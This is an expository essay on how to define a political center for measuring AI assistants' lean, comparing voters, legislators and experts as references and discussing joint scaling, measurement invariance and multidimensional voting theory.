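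Many people answer survey questions about policies they have barely thought about. Random answers alone don't reverse a majority, however. If 60% of people would support a policy on reflection and a fifth of all respondents toss a coin instead, the survey will show

$$0.8\times 0.6+0.2\times 0.5=0.58$$

Errors that all go the same way do more damage than random ones because averaging doesn't remove them. For example, people may say yes to whatever the survey proposes, or a majority could be misinformed in the same way.

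One remedy is to give more weight to informed respondents. In Broockman's data, the most educated and politically engaged citizens tended to hold the most moderate policy views, even though ideological scales make them look the most extreme. But voters were an attractive reference because each person counts equally, and weighting by knowledge gives that up. Referendums such as Switzerland's follow a public campaign and still count each voter equally, but few countries hold enough of them to cover the questions people ask an assistant.

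Wording is easier to deal with. In the minimum-wage example, a researcher can make the same centrist look conservative by asking about $20 or liberal by asking about $5. One of the researchers behind the *Moderates* study says in APSR's *Conversation with Authors* that people in the middle would be easier to see if surveys asked more continuous questions. A survey could ask about several amounts. If 70% of respondents want a minimum wage of at least $10, 55% at least $12 and 45% at least $15, the median person wants something from $12 up to just under $15. An assistant could state that position, and it doesn't depend on which amount a researcher picked. Not every issue has a natural unit like dollars, though, and somebody still has to write the options for abortion or policing.

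The most serious objection is that a majority can be hostile to a minority. If a group makes up 5% of the population and 55% of everyone else wants to restrict its rights, the restriction has 52% support even if every member of the group opposes it. Broockman and Lauderdale point out, following earlier work by Philip Converse, that sympathy or hostility toward social groups shapes people's answers on many issues. An assistant centered on the median voter would reproduce that hostility in its answers. Using legislators as the reference has the same problem, since the same majority elects them.

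Democracies use constitutions and courts to limit what majorities may do, and a developer could do the same by leaving basic rights out of the survey items. But people disagree about which rights are basic. The Cooperative Election Study items cover both abortion and gun control, and many Americans regard access to abortion or ownership of a gun as a right that no majority should be able to take away. Excluding only one of these issues would favor one side. A developer can reduce this problem by taking the exclusions from an existing constitution or human rights treaty and publishing them before measuring any model, but the list would still come from lawyers and politicians rather than the median voter.

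## Experts as the reference

Experts can help define a center in two ways that are easy to confuse. Political scientists can judge where the parties stand, for example by placing one at 7 on a left–right scale. The parties are then still the anchor population, because these placements don't show which party the experts themselves prefer. Alternatively, specialists such as economists can answer policy questions themselves, and the middle of their answers becomes the center.

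### How political scientists place parties

The Chapel Hill Expert Survey is the longest-running expert survey of European parties. For its latest wave, 609 political scientists placed 279 parties in 31 countries (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025, *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*). The codebook by Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues (2020), *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey*, defines the scales. On the economic scale, 0 is extreme left, 5 is center and 10 is extreme right, and parties on the left want government to play an active role in the economy. The GAL-TAN scale covers social and cultural values, from 0 for parties that favor personal freedoms such as abortion rights and same-sex marriage to 10 for parties that put order and tradition first. A party's score is the mean of the experts' answers.

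Each party's mean placement comes from a small group of experts. *Chapel Hill Expert Survey 2017* (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2018) had 15 experts for the Netherlands and 14 for Spain. If 15 experts' placements of a party have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the mean is about 0.4 points.

The experts' own politics could also affect their placements. *Experts' political preferences and their impact on ideological bias* (Curini, 2010) estimated the ideal points of the experts in an earlier survey and found evidence of ideological bias in almost 16% of cases, especially for right-wing parties.

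De la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions*, have more reassuring results from Chapel Hill surveys on several continents. Experts had placed three invented parties as well as the real ones. Party A wants redistribution and steeply progressive taxes, party B wants small government, and party C wants welfare policies within a market economy. Because every expert read the same descriptions, differences in the placements reveal differences in how experts use the scale. The researchers modeled expert i's placement of party j as

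$$Y_{ij}=\alpha_i+\beta_i X_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where X is the party's position after removing the experts' distortions. A positive α means that the expert places every party too far right, and a β above 1 means that the expert exaggerates the distances between parties.

The distortions were small. North American experts placed parties 0.14 too far left on average and Latin American experts 0.09 too far right, on a scale where the parties' positions had a standard deviation of 0.81. Experts at opposite ends of the political spectrum were predicted to differ by about 0.15. Corrected and uncorrected scores correlated at 0.992, and no party shifted by more than a tenth of the full range. Expert scores are therefore a sound way to order parties, particularly within one region.

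Expert placements don't supply a center, though. Suppose experts place five parties at 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8, and these parties hold 10, 15, 20, 30 and 25 of a parliament's 100 seats. The median party is at 4, but the median member belongs to the party at 7. An assistant at 5, which the survey labels "center", is to the right of the median party and to the left of the median member. Experts also disagree about what the label means. De la Cerda and colleagues found that North American experts placed party C in their study considerably further left than experts elsewhere did.

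### Motions in three parliaments

Chen and colleagues used Chapel Hill expert scores to turn models' votes on Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions into positions. They kept only the clauses that state what a motion would do, because the introductions often argue for it. They coded each party's vote as 1 for and −1 against, and coded abstentions in Spain as 0. They then fitted a partial least squares regression, which finds combinations of motions on which the parties' votes vary with their expert scores and uses those combinations to predict the scores. They asked each model to vote on the motions and put its votes into the fitted equations. This is a form of projection, because the models' votes did not affect the fit.

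To check the mapping, the researchers left out one party at a time and predicted its scores from the others. The predictions recovered 81% to 97% of the variance in the expert scores. If R² is that share, the typical error in scale points is roughly

$$\text{SD of the party scores}\times\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the error would be between 0.4 and 1.1 points. Estimates with that much error can distinguish a socialist party from a conservative one, but often can't show which side of 5 a model is on.

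| Parliament | Where the models landed | Highest voting agreement | Lowest voting agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | about 4–6 on left–right and 5–6 on GAL-TAN | Socialist Party, Party for the Animals, GreenLeft–Labour, DENK | Party for Freedom, Forum for Democracy |
| Norway | further toward the left and GAL, near Labour and the parties to its left | Red Party, Socialist Left, Greens | Conservatives, Progress Party |
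| Spain | slightly further right, closest to the Socialists and two Catalan parties | left-wing parties | People's Party, Vox |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models are center-left on economics and liberal-progressive on culture. The Dutch positions fit that description poorly. A range of 4 to 6 straddles the center of the survey's scale, and 5 to 6 on GAL-TAN is slightly on the traditional side. Yet GreenLeft–Labour and the Party for the Animals, the parties the models agreed with most, are at about 1 to 2 on GAL-TAN.

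The regression itself may pull models toward the middle. Imagine a parliament with a left-wing party at 2 and a right-wing party at 8. The left-wing party votes for 60 of 100 motions and the right-wing party votes for the other 40. If every motion has the same weight, a voter's position is

$$5+0.03\times(\text{votes with the right}-\text{votes with the left})$$

A model that votes by coin toss will score near 5. A model that votes for every motion will score 4.4 and agree with the left-wing party on 60 motions and the right-wing party on 40. It will look center-left by both measures, even though its votes don't depend on the content of the motions.

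GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, at least, did not answer at random. They gave nearly all of their probability to one answer and rarely changed it when the researchers reworded the prompt. But a model that always voted "for" would be just as certain and stable. Researchers could check for this by estimating positions for two artificial voters, one that always votes "for" and one that votes at random, and publishing them next to the models' positions.

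A second experiment gives better evidence of a political lean. The researchers attributed each motion to every party in turn and compared the share of motions each model supported with its share when no party was named. Most models supported fewer motions when the prompt named a right-wing conservative or far-right party, and GPT-4o mini's support fell sharply in all three countries. A habit of voting "for" can't explain this, because the text of the motions stayed the same.

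All the models were small or old when the study appeared in January 2026. Apart from the two GPT models, the general-purpose ones had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method is easy to repeat with newer models, but these results don't describe the assistants people use now.

### Experts' own policy views

A developer might instead ask specialists what policies they favor and use their median as the center. That median would depend on who becomes a specialist. Experts have political positions, as Curini's estimates for political scientists illustrate, and nobody elects them to represent the public. Supreme Court justices still divide politically despite their expertise in the law.

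It matters less how often experts disagree than whether they disagree along political lines. Suppose that a survey puts two statements to left-leaning and right-leaning economists, with these invented results:

| Statement | Left-leaning economists who agree | Right-leaning economists who agree | Panel with 60% on the left | Panel with 40% on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent caps reduce the supply of rental housing | 90% | 96% | 92% | 94% |
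| The government should raise the minimum wage | 80% | 20% | 56% | 44% |

The result for rent caps hardly depends on the panel's politics. The majority on the minimum wage reverses when the panel changes, so it reflects who was on the panel more than what economists know. Anyone using such a survey should publish the results by political leaning, or reweight them to a balanced panel and check which majorities remain.

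The two statements also differ in that the first is about what a policy does and the second is about what a government should do. Economists could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the second. Suppose they all expect a higher minimum wage to give ten workers an extra $2,000 a year each and to eliminate an eleventh worker's $20,000-a-year job. Total earnings stay the same. Whether the gain to the ten justifies the loss to the eleventh depends on how much weight each deserves, and an economics degree gives nobody special authority to decide that.

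On questions of fact, well-supported expert agreement should override any political center. If half of a parliament denied that smoking causes cancer, an answer midway between the two sides would still be wrong. An assistant should state what the evidence supports, including how uncertain it is, regardless of which party the answer favors.

Factual items should therefore stay out of the scale that measures neutrality. Suppose an assistant's answers to 40 questions of value average 0 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If the test adds ten factual questions on which the evidence favors the left's answer, and the assistant gets them all right, its average falls to −0.2. To return to 0, the assistant would have to get facts wrong or move right on values.

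Many survey items mix factual predictions with value judgments. Answering "Is free trade good for the country?" requires a prediction about incomes and a judgment about whether cheaper goods make up for closed factories. A researcher can split the item, asking experts what would happen to prices and jobs and asking voters whether the tradeoff is worth it. The split will not always be clean, because choosing which effects to study is partly a value judgment, but it limits experts' authority to the questions they are trained to answer.

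### Language models as the experts

Expert surveys are slow and need many volunteers, so researchers have tried using language models to place politicians. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 every possible pair of senators from the Congress of 2019–2020, 5,151 pairs in all, and asked which of the two was more conservative or more liberal. They turned the answers into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model:

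$$\log\frac{P(i\text{ is the more conservative})}{P(j\text{ is the more conservative})}=\lambda_i-\lambda_j$$

Here λ is a senator's position. If two senators are 1.5 units apart, the model should choose the one further to the right as the more conservative 82% of the time.

The positions from the pairwise method correlated with NOMINATE scores at 0.967. GPT-3.5's direct scores in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, averaged over random orderings of the list of senators, correlated at 0.97. Much of this agreement comes from separating Democrats from Republicans, which is easy. Within the Republican Party, the correlations fell to 0.649 for the pairwise method and 0.72 for the direct one.

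Wu and colleagues argue that ChatGPT was not simply repeating NOMINATE scores. ChatGPT placed the Democrat Joe Manchin to the right of the Republican Susan Collins, whereas NOMINATE shows no overlap between the parties. Its placements also matched political activists' opinions of the senators better than NOMINATE did. This is good evidence against copying, but a model trained on the opinions of journalists and activists still does not provide an independent measure.

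Wu, one of the same researchers, extended the method to government agencies in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025). Three open-weight models compared 123 US federal agencies in pairs, and the resulting positions correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with a 2014 survey of federal executives.

Pairwise comparisons can't locate a center, because their formula uses only the differences between positions. High correlations can't validate one either, because a correlation stays the same if a model places everyone too far left or squeezes everyone toward the middle. *Using Generative AI to Calculate Party Positions* (Caliskan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models, all now old, with trained human coders on party manifestos from Germany, Britain and the United States. On average, the models placed left-wing and right-wing manifestos 73.64% closer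 to the center than the coders did. At that average, a party that the coders put 3 points from the center would be about 0.8 points away.

Using a model to measure its own politics is circular. Suppose a model treats a mildly left-wing claim as fact. It will use the claim in its essays, then grade those essays as if the claim were not political. On a left-right scale, human coders might place the essays at 4 and a centrist party at 5, while the model places both at 5 and reports no lean. If the model instead placed everything one point too far right, the party would be at 6 and the essays at 5, and the distance between them would still be correct. But a model's errors are likely to be largest for the political claims it treats as fact, which are the ones a researcher most needs to find.

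A grader from another developer helps only if it makes different mistakes. *How and why party position estimates from manifestos expert and party elite* (Ecker et al., 2021) gives the general rule that agreement between measures is evidence of their validity as long as their errors aren't correlated. In Wu's study of agencies, Mistral Small 3 and Phi-4, which come from different companies, correlated with each other at 0.92 but with the human survey at only 0.80 and 0.82. This may be because the agencies' reputations have changed since 2014, or because the two models share some errors.

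Human coders should therefore read at least a random sample of an assistant's answers without knowing who wrote them. Researchers could also have the grading model place the three invented Chapel Hill parties and compare its placements with the experts'. This would show whether the model generally shifts placements in one direction or squeezes them together, but not whether it misjudges its own views. Rovny and colleagues note that researchers still use the Chapel Hill scores as the standard check on party positions estimated by models.

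Wu would let models replace expert surveys only when researchers have a substantive reason to study the quantity and can no longer run a survey that was once possible. An assistant's political position doesn't meet the second condition, because people can still read its answers.

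## Putting voters, legislators and assistants on one scale

The models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested look moderate compared with members of Congress but liberal compared with American voters. Both results could be right if legislators are more spread out than voters. Suppose that, on a common scale, voters who are strong Democrats average −0.6 and those who are strong Republicans average 0.8, while Democrats in Congress are at −1.2 and Republicans in Congress are at 1.2. An assistant at −0.7 would be to the left of the average strong Democratic voter but well inside the gap between the parties in Congress.

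A difference in spread can't fully explain the contrast between the two scales, because the order of the models also changes. Phi 3.5 MoE is among the most liberal models on the congressional scale and among the most conservative on the voter scale, and GLM 5 Turbo is the reverse. Changing a scale's center or units would change all the models' scores but not their order, so some of the contrast must come from the items, the roles in the prompts, or noise in the answers. Measuring how much requires putting voters, legislators and assistants on the same scale.

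### How bridging items connect two groups

Joint scaling means fitting one scale to two or more groups at once so that researchers can compare their positions. The groups need something in common, usually bridging items, which all the groups have answered. They can also share people, such as House members who later enter the Senate, if the researcher assumes that those members' views stayed the same. *Using Joint Scaling Methods to Study Ideology and Representation* connects 11,245 survey respondents from 18 Latin American countries through their ratings of well-known leaders, including Fidel Castro and Barack Obama.

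The method is easiest to follow if the researcher first fits each group separately. Each scale then has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Suppose that a bill and a matching survey question have discrimination b_V and cutpoint c_V on the voters' scale, and b_L and c_L on the legislators' scale. If the item works the same way in both groups, a legislator must have the same probability of a yes whichever scale the researcher uses. Setting the exponents in the item response formula equal gives a conversion from one scale to the other:

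$$x_V = c_V + \frac{b_L}{b_V}\,(x_L - c_L)$$

With b_V = 1, c_V = 0.2, b_L = 2 and c_L = 0.1, a legislator at 0.9 on the legislators' scale is at 1.8 on the voters' scale. The item divides legislators twice as sharply as voters, so one unit on the legislators' scale converts to two on the voters' scale.

A single bridging item always gives a conversion that fits perfectly, so the data can't show that it is wrong. This is a problem because legislators might be no further apart than voters and simply vote more predictably. Two items with different cutpoints can distinguish these explanations:

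| | Discrimination of both items | Cutpoint of item A | Cutpoint of item B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Legislators, if twice as spread out as voters | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Legislators, if equally spread out but half as noisy | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If legislators are twice as spread out, both items imply doubling every legislator's position. If they are only less noisy, item A puts a legislator at 2x_L and item B puts the same legislator at 2x_L − 1, which can't both be right. In the second case, a program that assumes common parameters will still return an answer, but it will probably place the legislators too far apart.

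### Members of Congress beside their own voters

In *Leapfrog Representation and Extremism*, Bafumi and Herron (2010) used joint scaling to study how well Congress represents the public. They combined recorded votes from 2005–2008 with survey answers from about 8,200 people around the 2006 election. Seventeen survey items linked these voters to elected officials. Most asked respondents how they would vote on something Congress had voted on, such as renewing the Patriot Act. One asked whether they approved of President George W. Bush, and the researchers assumed that Bush himself would answer yes. To link the House and the Senate, they used 26 votes on conference reports, which are identical in both chambers, and four members who had moved from one chamber to the other.

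They found that members of Congress were more extreme than the people they represented. Only 4% to 9% of voters whose House member belonged to their own party were more extreme than that member, depending on the party and the Congress. They also compared each senator from 36 large states with the state's median voter in each Congress, and none of the 144 uncertainty intervals for the difference included zero.

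The median House member was to the right of the median voter in 2005–2006 and to the left in 2007–2008, after Democrats won the chamber. Bafumi and Herron call this leapfrog representation because the House median jumped over the median voter. House members were on average 0.10 to the right of their constituents before the election and 0.06 to the left afterward, but the average distance between them, regardless of direction, was about 1.55 both times. This evidence suggests that Congress and the public differ much more in spread than in average position, as in the invented example with an assistant at −0.7.

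These results call for caution. In a 2007 draft of *Preference Aggregation, Representation, and Elected American Political Institutions*, Bafumi and Herron concluded that the medians of both chambers represented the median voter very well after the 2006 election, but in the published version they found the new House median too liberal. They also report that the political scientist Stephen Jessee used a similar method on votes from 2004 and 2005 and found voters to be more extreme than senators. They suggest that Jessee's bullet-point summaries of bills may have drawn more extreme answers, or that the additional survey questions in their own data made voters look moderate. Neither explanation is established, but which group appears more extreme may depend on how a survey describes a bill.

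### Correlated positions need not be close

A 1963 study by Warren Miller and Donald Stokes compared the views of American legislators and their constituents mainly through correlations. Christopher Achen objected in the 1970s that correlated positions need not be close. If the voters in three districts are at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, their positions correlate perfectly with those of representatives at −1.5, 0 and 1.5, who are three times as far from zero. They also correlate perfectly with those of representatives at 1.5, 2 and 2.5, who are all two units too far right. Achen proposed measuring the squared distance between voters and representatives instead, but that requires a common scale.

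Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013), in *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, argue that joint scaling hasn't put voters and legislators on a common scale. It works only if each bridging item has the same cutpoint and discrimination for legislators as for voters. Bafumi and Herron acknowledge that they couldn't have connected voters to Congress without this assumption. Lewis and Tausanovitch doubt it because survey respondents answer quickly, with little information and nothing at stake, while legislators have trained staff and hear from lobbyists and colleagues. A respondent may see a bill as environmental policy, while a legislator may see it as a decision about which districts get energy spending.

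They tested the assumption on Jessee's data and on Bafumi and Herron's. For each dataset, they fitted one model in which voters and legislators shared the bridging items' parameters and another in which each group had its own.

| | Jessee's data | Bafumi and Herron's data |
|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood, shared parameters | −41,906 | −154,619 |
| Log likelihood, separate parameters | −40,775 | −152,981 |
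| Legislators' votes on bridging items predicted correctly, shared parameters | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Legislators' votes on bridging items predicted correctly, separate parameters | 88.3% | 88.4% |

Separate parameters for voters and legislators fit far better than shared ones, even after allowing for the larger number of parameters. Almost all of the improvement is in predicting legislators' votes on the bridging items, while voters' answers to those items are about as predictable either way. Voters greatly outnumber legislators, so the shared parameters mostly describe how voters respond.

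With this much data, a test can reject exact equality over differences too small to matter. So Lewis and Tausanovitch also shifted and stretched the legislators' positions, refitting the items each time, to see how much worse the fit became. In Bafumi and Herron's data, doubling the legislators' spread, halving it, or moving every legislator by a quarter of a standard deviation worsened the fit no more than assuming shared parameters already had. Someone who accepts that assumption despite its poor fit therefore has no statistical reason to reject a Congress half as spread out. This makes the finding that legislators are extreme much less secure, though it doesn't show that they are moderate.

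Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, warns that the standard way of fitting citizens and politicians together can produce misleading results. The paper offers a model for checking how much the estimates depend on the assumptions behind them. One choice to check is whose answers determine the scale. A researcher can fit the scale to citizens' answers and then place politicians on it, do the reverse, or fit it to both groups at once.

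Suppose that a questionnaire has five economic and five social items, and that economic items count twice as much on a scale fitted to legislators, while social items count twice as much on a scale fitted to citizens. An assistant with liberal answers on economics (−1 each) and conservative answers on social issues (+1 each) scores

$$\frac{5\times2\times(-1)+5\times1\times(+1)}{15}=-0.33$$

on the legislators' scale and +0.33 on the citizens' scale. If the researcher instead fits both groups together and includes thousands of citizens but only a few hundred legislators, the result will be close to the citizens' scale. Anyone who reports an assistant's position on a joint scale should therefore also report it on the scales fitted to each group alone.

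### Consistent or extreme

Even perfect bridging items would leave the objection that Broockman raises to ideological scales, which is that an average across issues measures how consistently a person takes one side, not how extreme their views are. Suppose that a legislator and a voter each choose among seven policies on two issues, numbered from left to right with 4 in the middle:

| | Choice on healthcare | Choice on immigration | Average choice | Average of yes-or-no scores (−1 left, +1 right) | Average distance from 4 |
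|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | 5 | 5 | 5 | +1 | 1 |
| Voter | 1 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The voter's choices are three times as far from the middle as the legislator's, but the yes-or-no scores don't show it. Offering seven options doesn't help if the researcher then averages across issues, because the voter's average choice is still 4.

Broockman's own surveys avoid both the averages and the statistical bridging. Research assistants catalogued the positions of all 100 senators on each issue so that the answer options would include each party's typical position. Human judgment thus replaces the bridging items, one issue at a time. This is laborious and the judgments can be wrong, but other researchers can read the options and dispute them more easily than they could dispute an estimated discrimination parameter.

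Broockman's distinction may explain much of the puzzle about assistants. If v is the variance that Aldahoul and colleagues use to measure consistency, the average score lies √(1 − v) away from an even split:

| | Variance | Split between the two sides | Distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter, survey questions | 0.79 | 73–27 | 0.46 |
| Average model, survey questions | 0.60 | 82–18 | 0.63 |
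| Median model, bills | 0.66 | 79–21 | 0.58 |
| Median member of Congress, bills | 0.19 | 95–5 | 0.90 |

The typical model takes the same side about four times out of five on both kinds of item, which makes it more one-sided than the typical voter and much less one-sided than the typical member of Congress. A model could therefore look liberal beside voters and moderate beside legislators without changing its behavior, and without holding a more extreme view than the median voter on any single issue. The comparison is rough because the variance doesn't show which side a model takes, and bills that both parties supported may inflate the figure for models. The comparison also doesn't explain why GLM 5 Turbo and Phi 3.5 MoE trade places.

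### An assistant as a bridge

Assistants can answer both the bills and the survey questions, so a researcher might use them to link voters and legislators, much as Bafumi and Herron used members who changed chambers to link the House and Senate. Aldahoul and colleagues already have answers to both sets from about 40 models. But a shared respondent works as a bridge only if it expresses the same position both times, and the models' order changes between the two sets, which suggests that some don't. On the bills, GLM 5 Turbo falls in the gap between the congressional parties, near the conservative end. On the survey questions, it falls to the left of the average strong Democrat. A scale bridged through this model alone would place nearly the whole gap between the congressional parties to the left of the average strong Democrat, which can't be right.

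The assistant also has to respond to each item as people do, a property psychometricians call measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that no comparison between people and language models is valid without it. If an item's parameters differ significantly between a sample of people and a sample of models, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in models or doesn't exist in them.

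Under a weaker form of invariance, items have the same discriminations in both groups but can have different cutpoints. That would be enough to compare the distance between two assistants with the distance between two voters, but not to locate an assistant relative to the median voter, because moving all the cutpoints for assistants by 0.5 also moves their estimated positions by 0.5.

The best recent evidence on whether models respond to policies as people do comes from *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026). The study used data from 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults who chose between pairs of policy proposals. Open-weight models from three families then chose between the same pairs while playing each of these people, based on demographic details and, in some versions, the person's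 place on a numeric left–right scale.

In the main Chilean comparison, the models matched the person's actual choice 51% to 57% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed 12% to 31% of the models' choices across the three countries. The simulated people were also much more alike than the real ones. In the primary comparisons, their estimated positions had 0.4% to 10.5% of the human variance.

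The most worrying result for bridging is that when Qwen3-32B simulated Chileans, proposals that attracted the real left tended to attract the simulated right. The researchers measured how each proposal divided left from right among real and simulated Chileans, and the two measures had a correlation of −0.44. The correlation became +0.41 after they labeled the ends of the left–right scale "extreme left" and "extreme right". In France and Brazil, it was already positive and the labels made it stronger. In item response terms, a few words in the prompt reversed the direction of many discriminations in the Chilean simulation.

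These models were answering as other people, and an assistant answering for itself may interpret political items more accurately. The numeric scale may also have led the model to mistake which end was left, a problem that doesn't arise without a persona. But the result shows why a researcher should test an assistant's item parameters under the exact prompt the study uses.

It is difficult to test whether items work the same way for assistants as for voters and legislators, because a single assistant gives only one answer per item under a given prompt. An unexpected answer could reflect the assistant's position, an unusual reading of the item, or chance. Wachter and colleagues, describing checks for items that work differently across model families, note that a researcher can estimate item parameters for a group of models, but these groups are small. If 40 models each have a 0.9 probability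 of supporting an item with a discrimination of 2, the standard error of its cutpoint is about 0.26, even if the researcher knows every model's position exactly. Models from the same developer also resemble one another, so 40 models provide less information than 40 independent respondents.

### A joint design

An experiment that could settle the puzzle would have these parts:

1. Choose several dozen recent floor votes whose cutpoints are spread across the scale, from Congresses that each party controlled. Ask a representative sample of adults how they would vote, using short neutral descriptions, and give the assistants exactly the same text.
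2. Use one prompt for all items, with no instruction to play a voter or a legislator. Repeat it with different wordings and with the answer options reversed, and record refusals separately.
3. Fit voters and legislators with shared and with separate item parameters. Keep as bridges only the items that behave alike in both groups, and report how far legislators could shift or stretch without a noticeable loss of fit.
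4. Place the assistants on the resulting scale by projection. Then test whether the bridging items have the same parameters for assistants as for people.
5. Report each assistant's distance from the median voter, the House median and the midpoint between the parties, both overall and by issue.

If an assistant were still between the congressional parties and to the left of most voters, the contrast would reflect a real difference between voters and legislators. If its position relative to both groups became the same, the original contrast would have come from the items, prompts or separate scales. The third step might leave too few items to connect the groups. There would then be no sound common scale, and a developer would have to compare the assistant with each group separately.

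Nobody appears to have run this design. Aldahoul and colleagues come closest, but each of their comparisons has its own items, role and scale. Researchers often omit the parameter test even in studies of people. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which covers 155 countries, describes the right test for combining different survey programs but doesn't use it. It uses three other checks and doesn't claim that any of them tests invariance.

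Part of the experiment needs no new human data. Researchers could give the existing models the survey questions while telling them to play a member of the House, and the bills while telling them to play a voter. If GLM 5 Turbo stayed among the most liberal models on the survey questions and among the most conservative on the bills in both roles, the items would be the likely cause of its reversal. If it switched between the liberal and conservative ends when the role changed, the role would be the cause.

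## When politics has more than one dimension

Even a scale that voters, legislators and assistants share reduces each person's politics to a single number. Someone who wants higher taxes and stricter abortion laws may land in the middle of a left–right line, next to someone who wants the opposite on both. An ideal point model can separate the two by giving each person more than one position. With two dimensions, the probability of a yes is

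$$P(\text{yes})=\Phi(a+b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$$

where Φ is the probit curve, x₁ and x₂ are the person's positions, b₁ and b₂ measure how sharply the item divides people along each dimension, and a reflects how popular a yes is overall. Instead of a cutpoint, the item has a cutting line, along which yes and no are equally likely.

### How many dimensions to keep

Adding a dimension almost always improves the fit to the votes used to estimate the model, because it adds an unknown for every person and every item. For 100 senators and 534 roll calls, that is 634 more unknowns. Analysts therefore look for an improvement large enough to justify them. One check is the size of the discriminations. If hardly any item has a large b₂, the second dimension explains little about the votes. *Bayesian spatial voting model to characterize the legislative behavior* (2021), a study of the Colombian Senate, credits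 this approach to Simon Jackman. Another check compares the model's errors with the errors made by always guessing the more common vote. On a bill that passes 60 to 40, that guess makes 40 errors, so a model that makes 10 has removed 75% of them.

A model can still score well on these checks by fitting coincidences in the data. Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, therefore tested ideal point models on choices left out of the fitting. They used votes and survey answers from American politicians and the public, and found no evidence that models with several dimensions predict better than models with one. Some of the larger models did worse than a model without any ideal points.

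Marble and Tyler distinguish the number of dimensions from constraint, which is how much those shared dimensions determine people's answers. Suppose half the public says yes to an item, and consider a person at x = 1. Knowing that position raises the predicted probability of a yes from 0.50 to 0.98 if b = 2, but only to 0.62 if b = 0.3. Both populations are one-dimensional, but answers in the second depend mostly on other things. Marble and Tyler found that the American public resembles the second population much more than politicians do. Politicians were nearly as predictable in surveys as in roll calls, so party pressure on votes doesn't explain the difference.

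Researchers disagree about how many dimensions are needed to describe political positions. Poole and Rosenthal concluded in 1991 that one dimension is "largely (albeit not entirely) sufficient" for Congress (quoted in *Unfolding-Model-Based Visualization*, 2020). James Heckman and James Snyder argued for as many as eight. In *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data* (2011), Leibon, Pauls and colleagues grouped roll calls into clusters and predicted votes better than both NOMINATE and a six-dimensional model. Marble and Tyler cite one study of the public in which a second dimension nearly doubled the share of opinion that ideology explains.

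Predicting unseen answers is the right test for a reference point, because a center on a spurious dimension would be noise. But the test shows which dimensions matter only for the people in the data. An issue on which nearly everyone agrees can't form a dimension among them, even though an assistant may disagree with all of them about it. A researcher should therefore also hide some of the assistant's answers and check whether its position on the human scale predicts them.

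### The median stops being unique

If a second dimension is worth keeping, the center becomes harder to define, because the axis-by-axis median depends on how the axes are drawn. Suppose voters A, B and C have ideal points at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 4), where the first number is a position on taxes and the second a position on immigration. The median on each axis is 1, so the axis-by-axis median is (1, 1). If an analyst rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so that one measures the sum of the two positions and the other their difference, the axis-by-axis median becomes (2.5, 2.5) in the original coordinates, even though the voters haven't moved.

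The votes alone can't determine which axes are right. If the analyst rotates the positions of all the people and items together, every probability in the formula stays the same, just as it does in one dimension when the analyst moves the zero point.

Majority rule doesn't settle the matter either. If each voter prefers the nearer policy, (2.4, 1.2) beats (2.5, 2.5) with the votes of A and B. But majority preferences among (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2.4, 1.2) form a cycle, because (2, 2) beats (1, 1) with the votes of B and C, (2.4, 1.2) beats (2, 2), and (1, 1) beats (2.4, 1.2).

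Charles Plott showed in 1967 that only special arrangements of voters avoid this. With an odd number of voters, exactly one of whom is at the proposed center, the center is unbeatable only if the others form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. Voters at (2, 2), (0, 2), (5, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 3) meet this condition, so no point beats (2, 2). If the voter at (0, 2) moves to (0, 2.1), a point slightly above (2, 2) beats it. Theorists call the set of unbeatable points the core. Hu and Bailey (2024) note in *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting* that a core typically does not exist.

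Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that without an unbeatable point, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. With voters A, B and C, four votes are enough to reach a policy that all three like less than the one they started with:

| Policy | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Who prefers it to the previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.24 | 2.24 | |
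| (2.4, 1.2) | 2.68 | 1.61 | 3.13 | A and B |
| (−0.5, 2.5) | 2.55 | 4.74 | 2.12 | A and C |
| (2.8, 5) | 5.73 | 4.18 | 2.06 | B and C |
| (5, −2.5) | 5.59 | 3.64 | 7.63 | A and B |

The theorem removes a justification for using the median. On a single line, a developer can defend the median as the policy that a fair vote would choose, but in two dimensions a fair vote usually doesn't choose any particular point, and the result depends on who sets the agenda. An assistant isn't running a series of votes, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will drift to (5, −2.5).

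### Substitutes for the median

Several other definitions of the center survive a turn of the axes, but each gives something up.

| Center | Location for voters A, B and C | Changes if the analyst turns the axes? | Changes if one axis counts for more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-by-axis median | (1, 1) or (2.5, 2.5) | yes | no |
| Geometric median | (1.63, 1.63) | no | yes |
| Center of the yolk | (1.65, 1.65) | no | yes |
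| Uncovered set | a region | no | yes |

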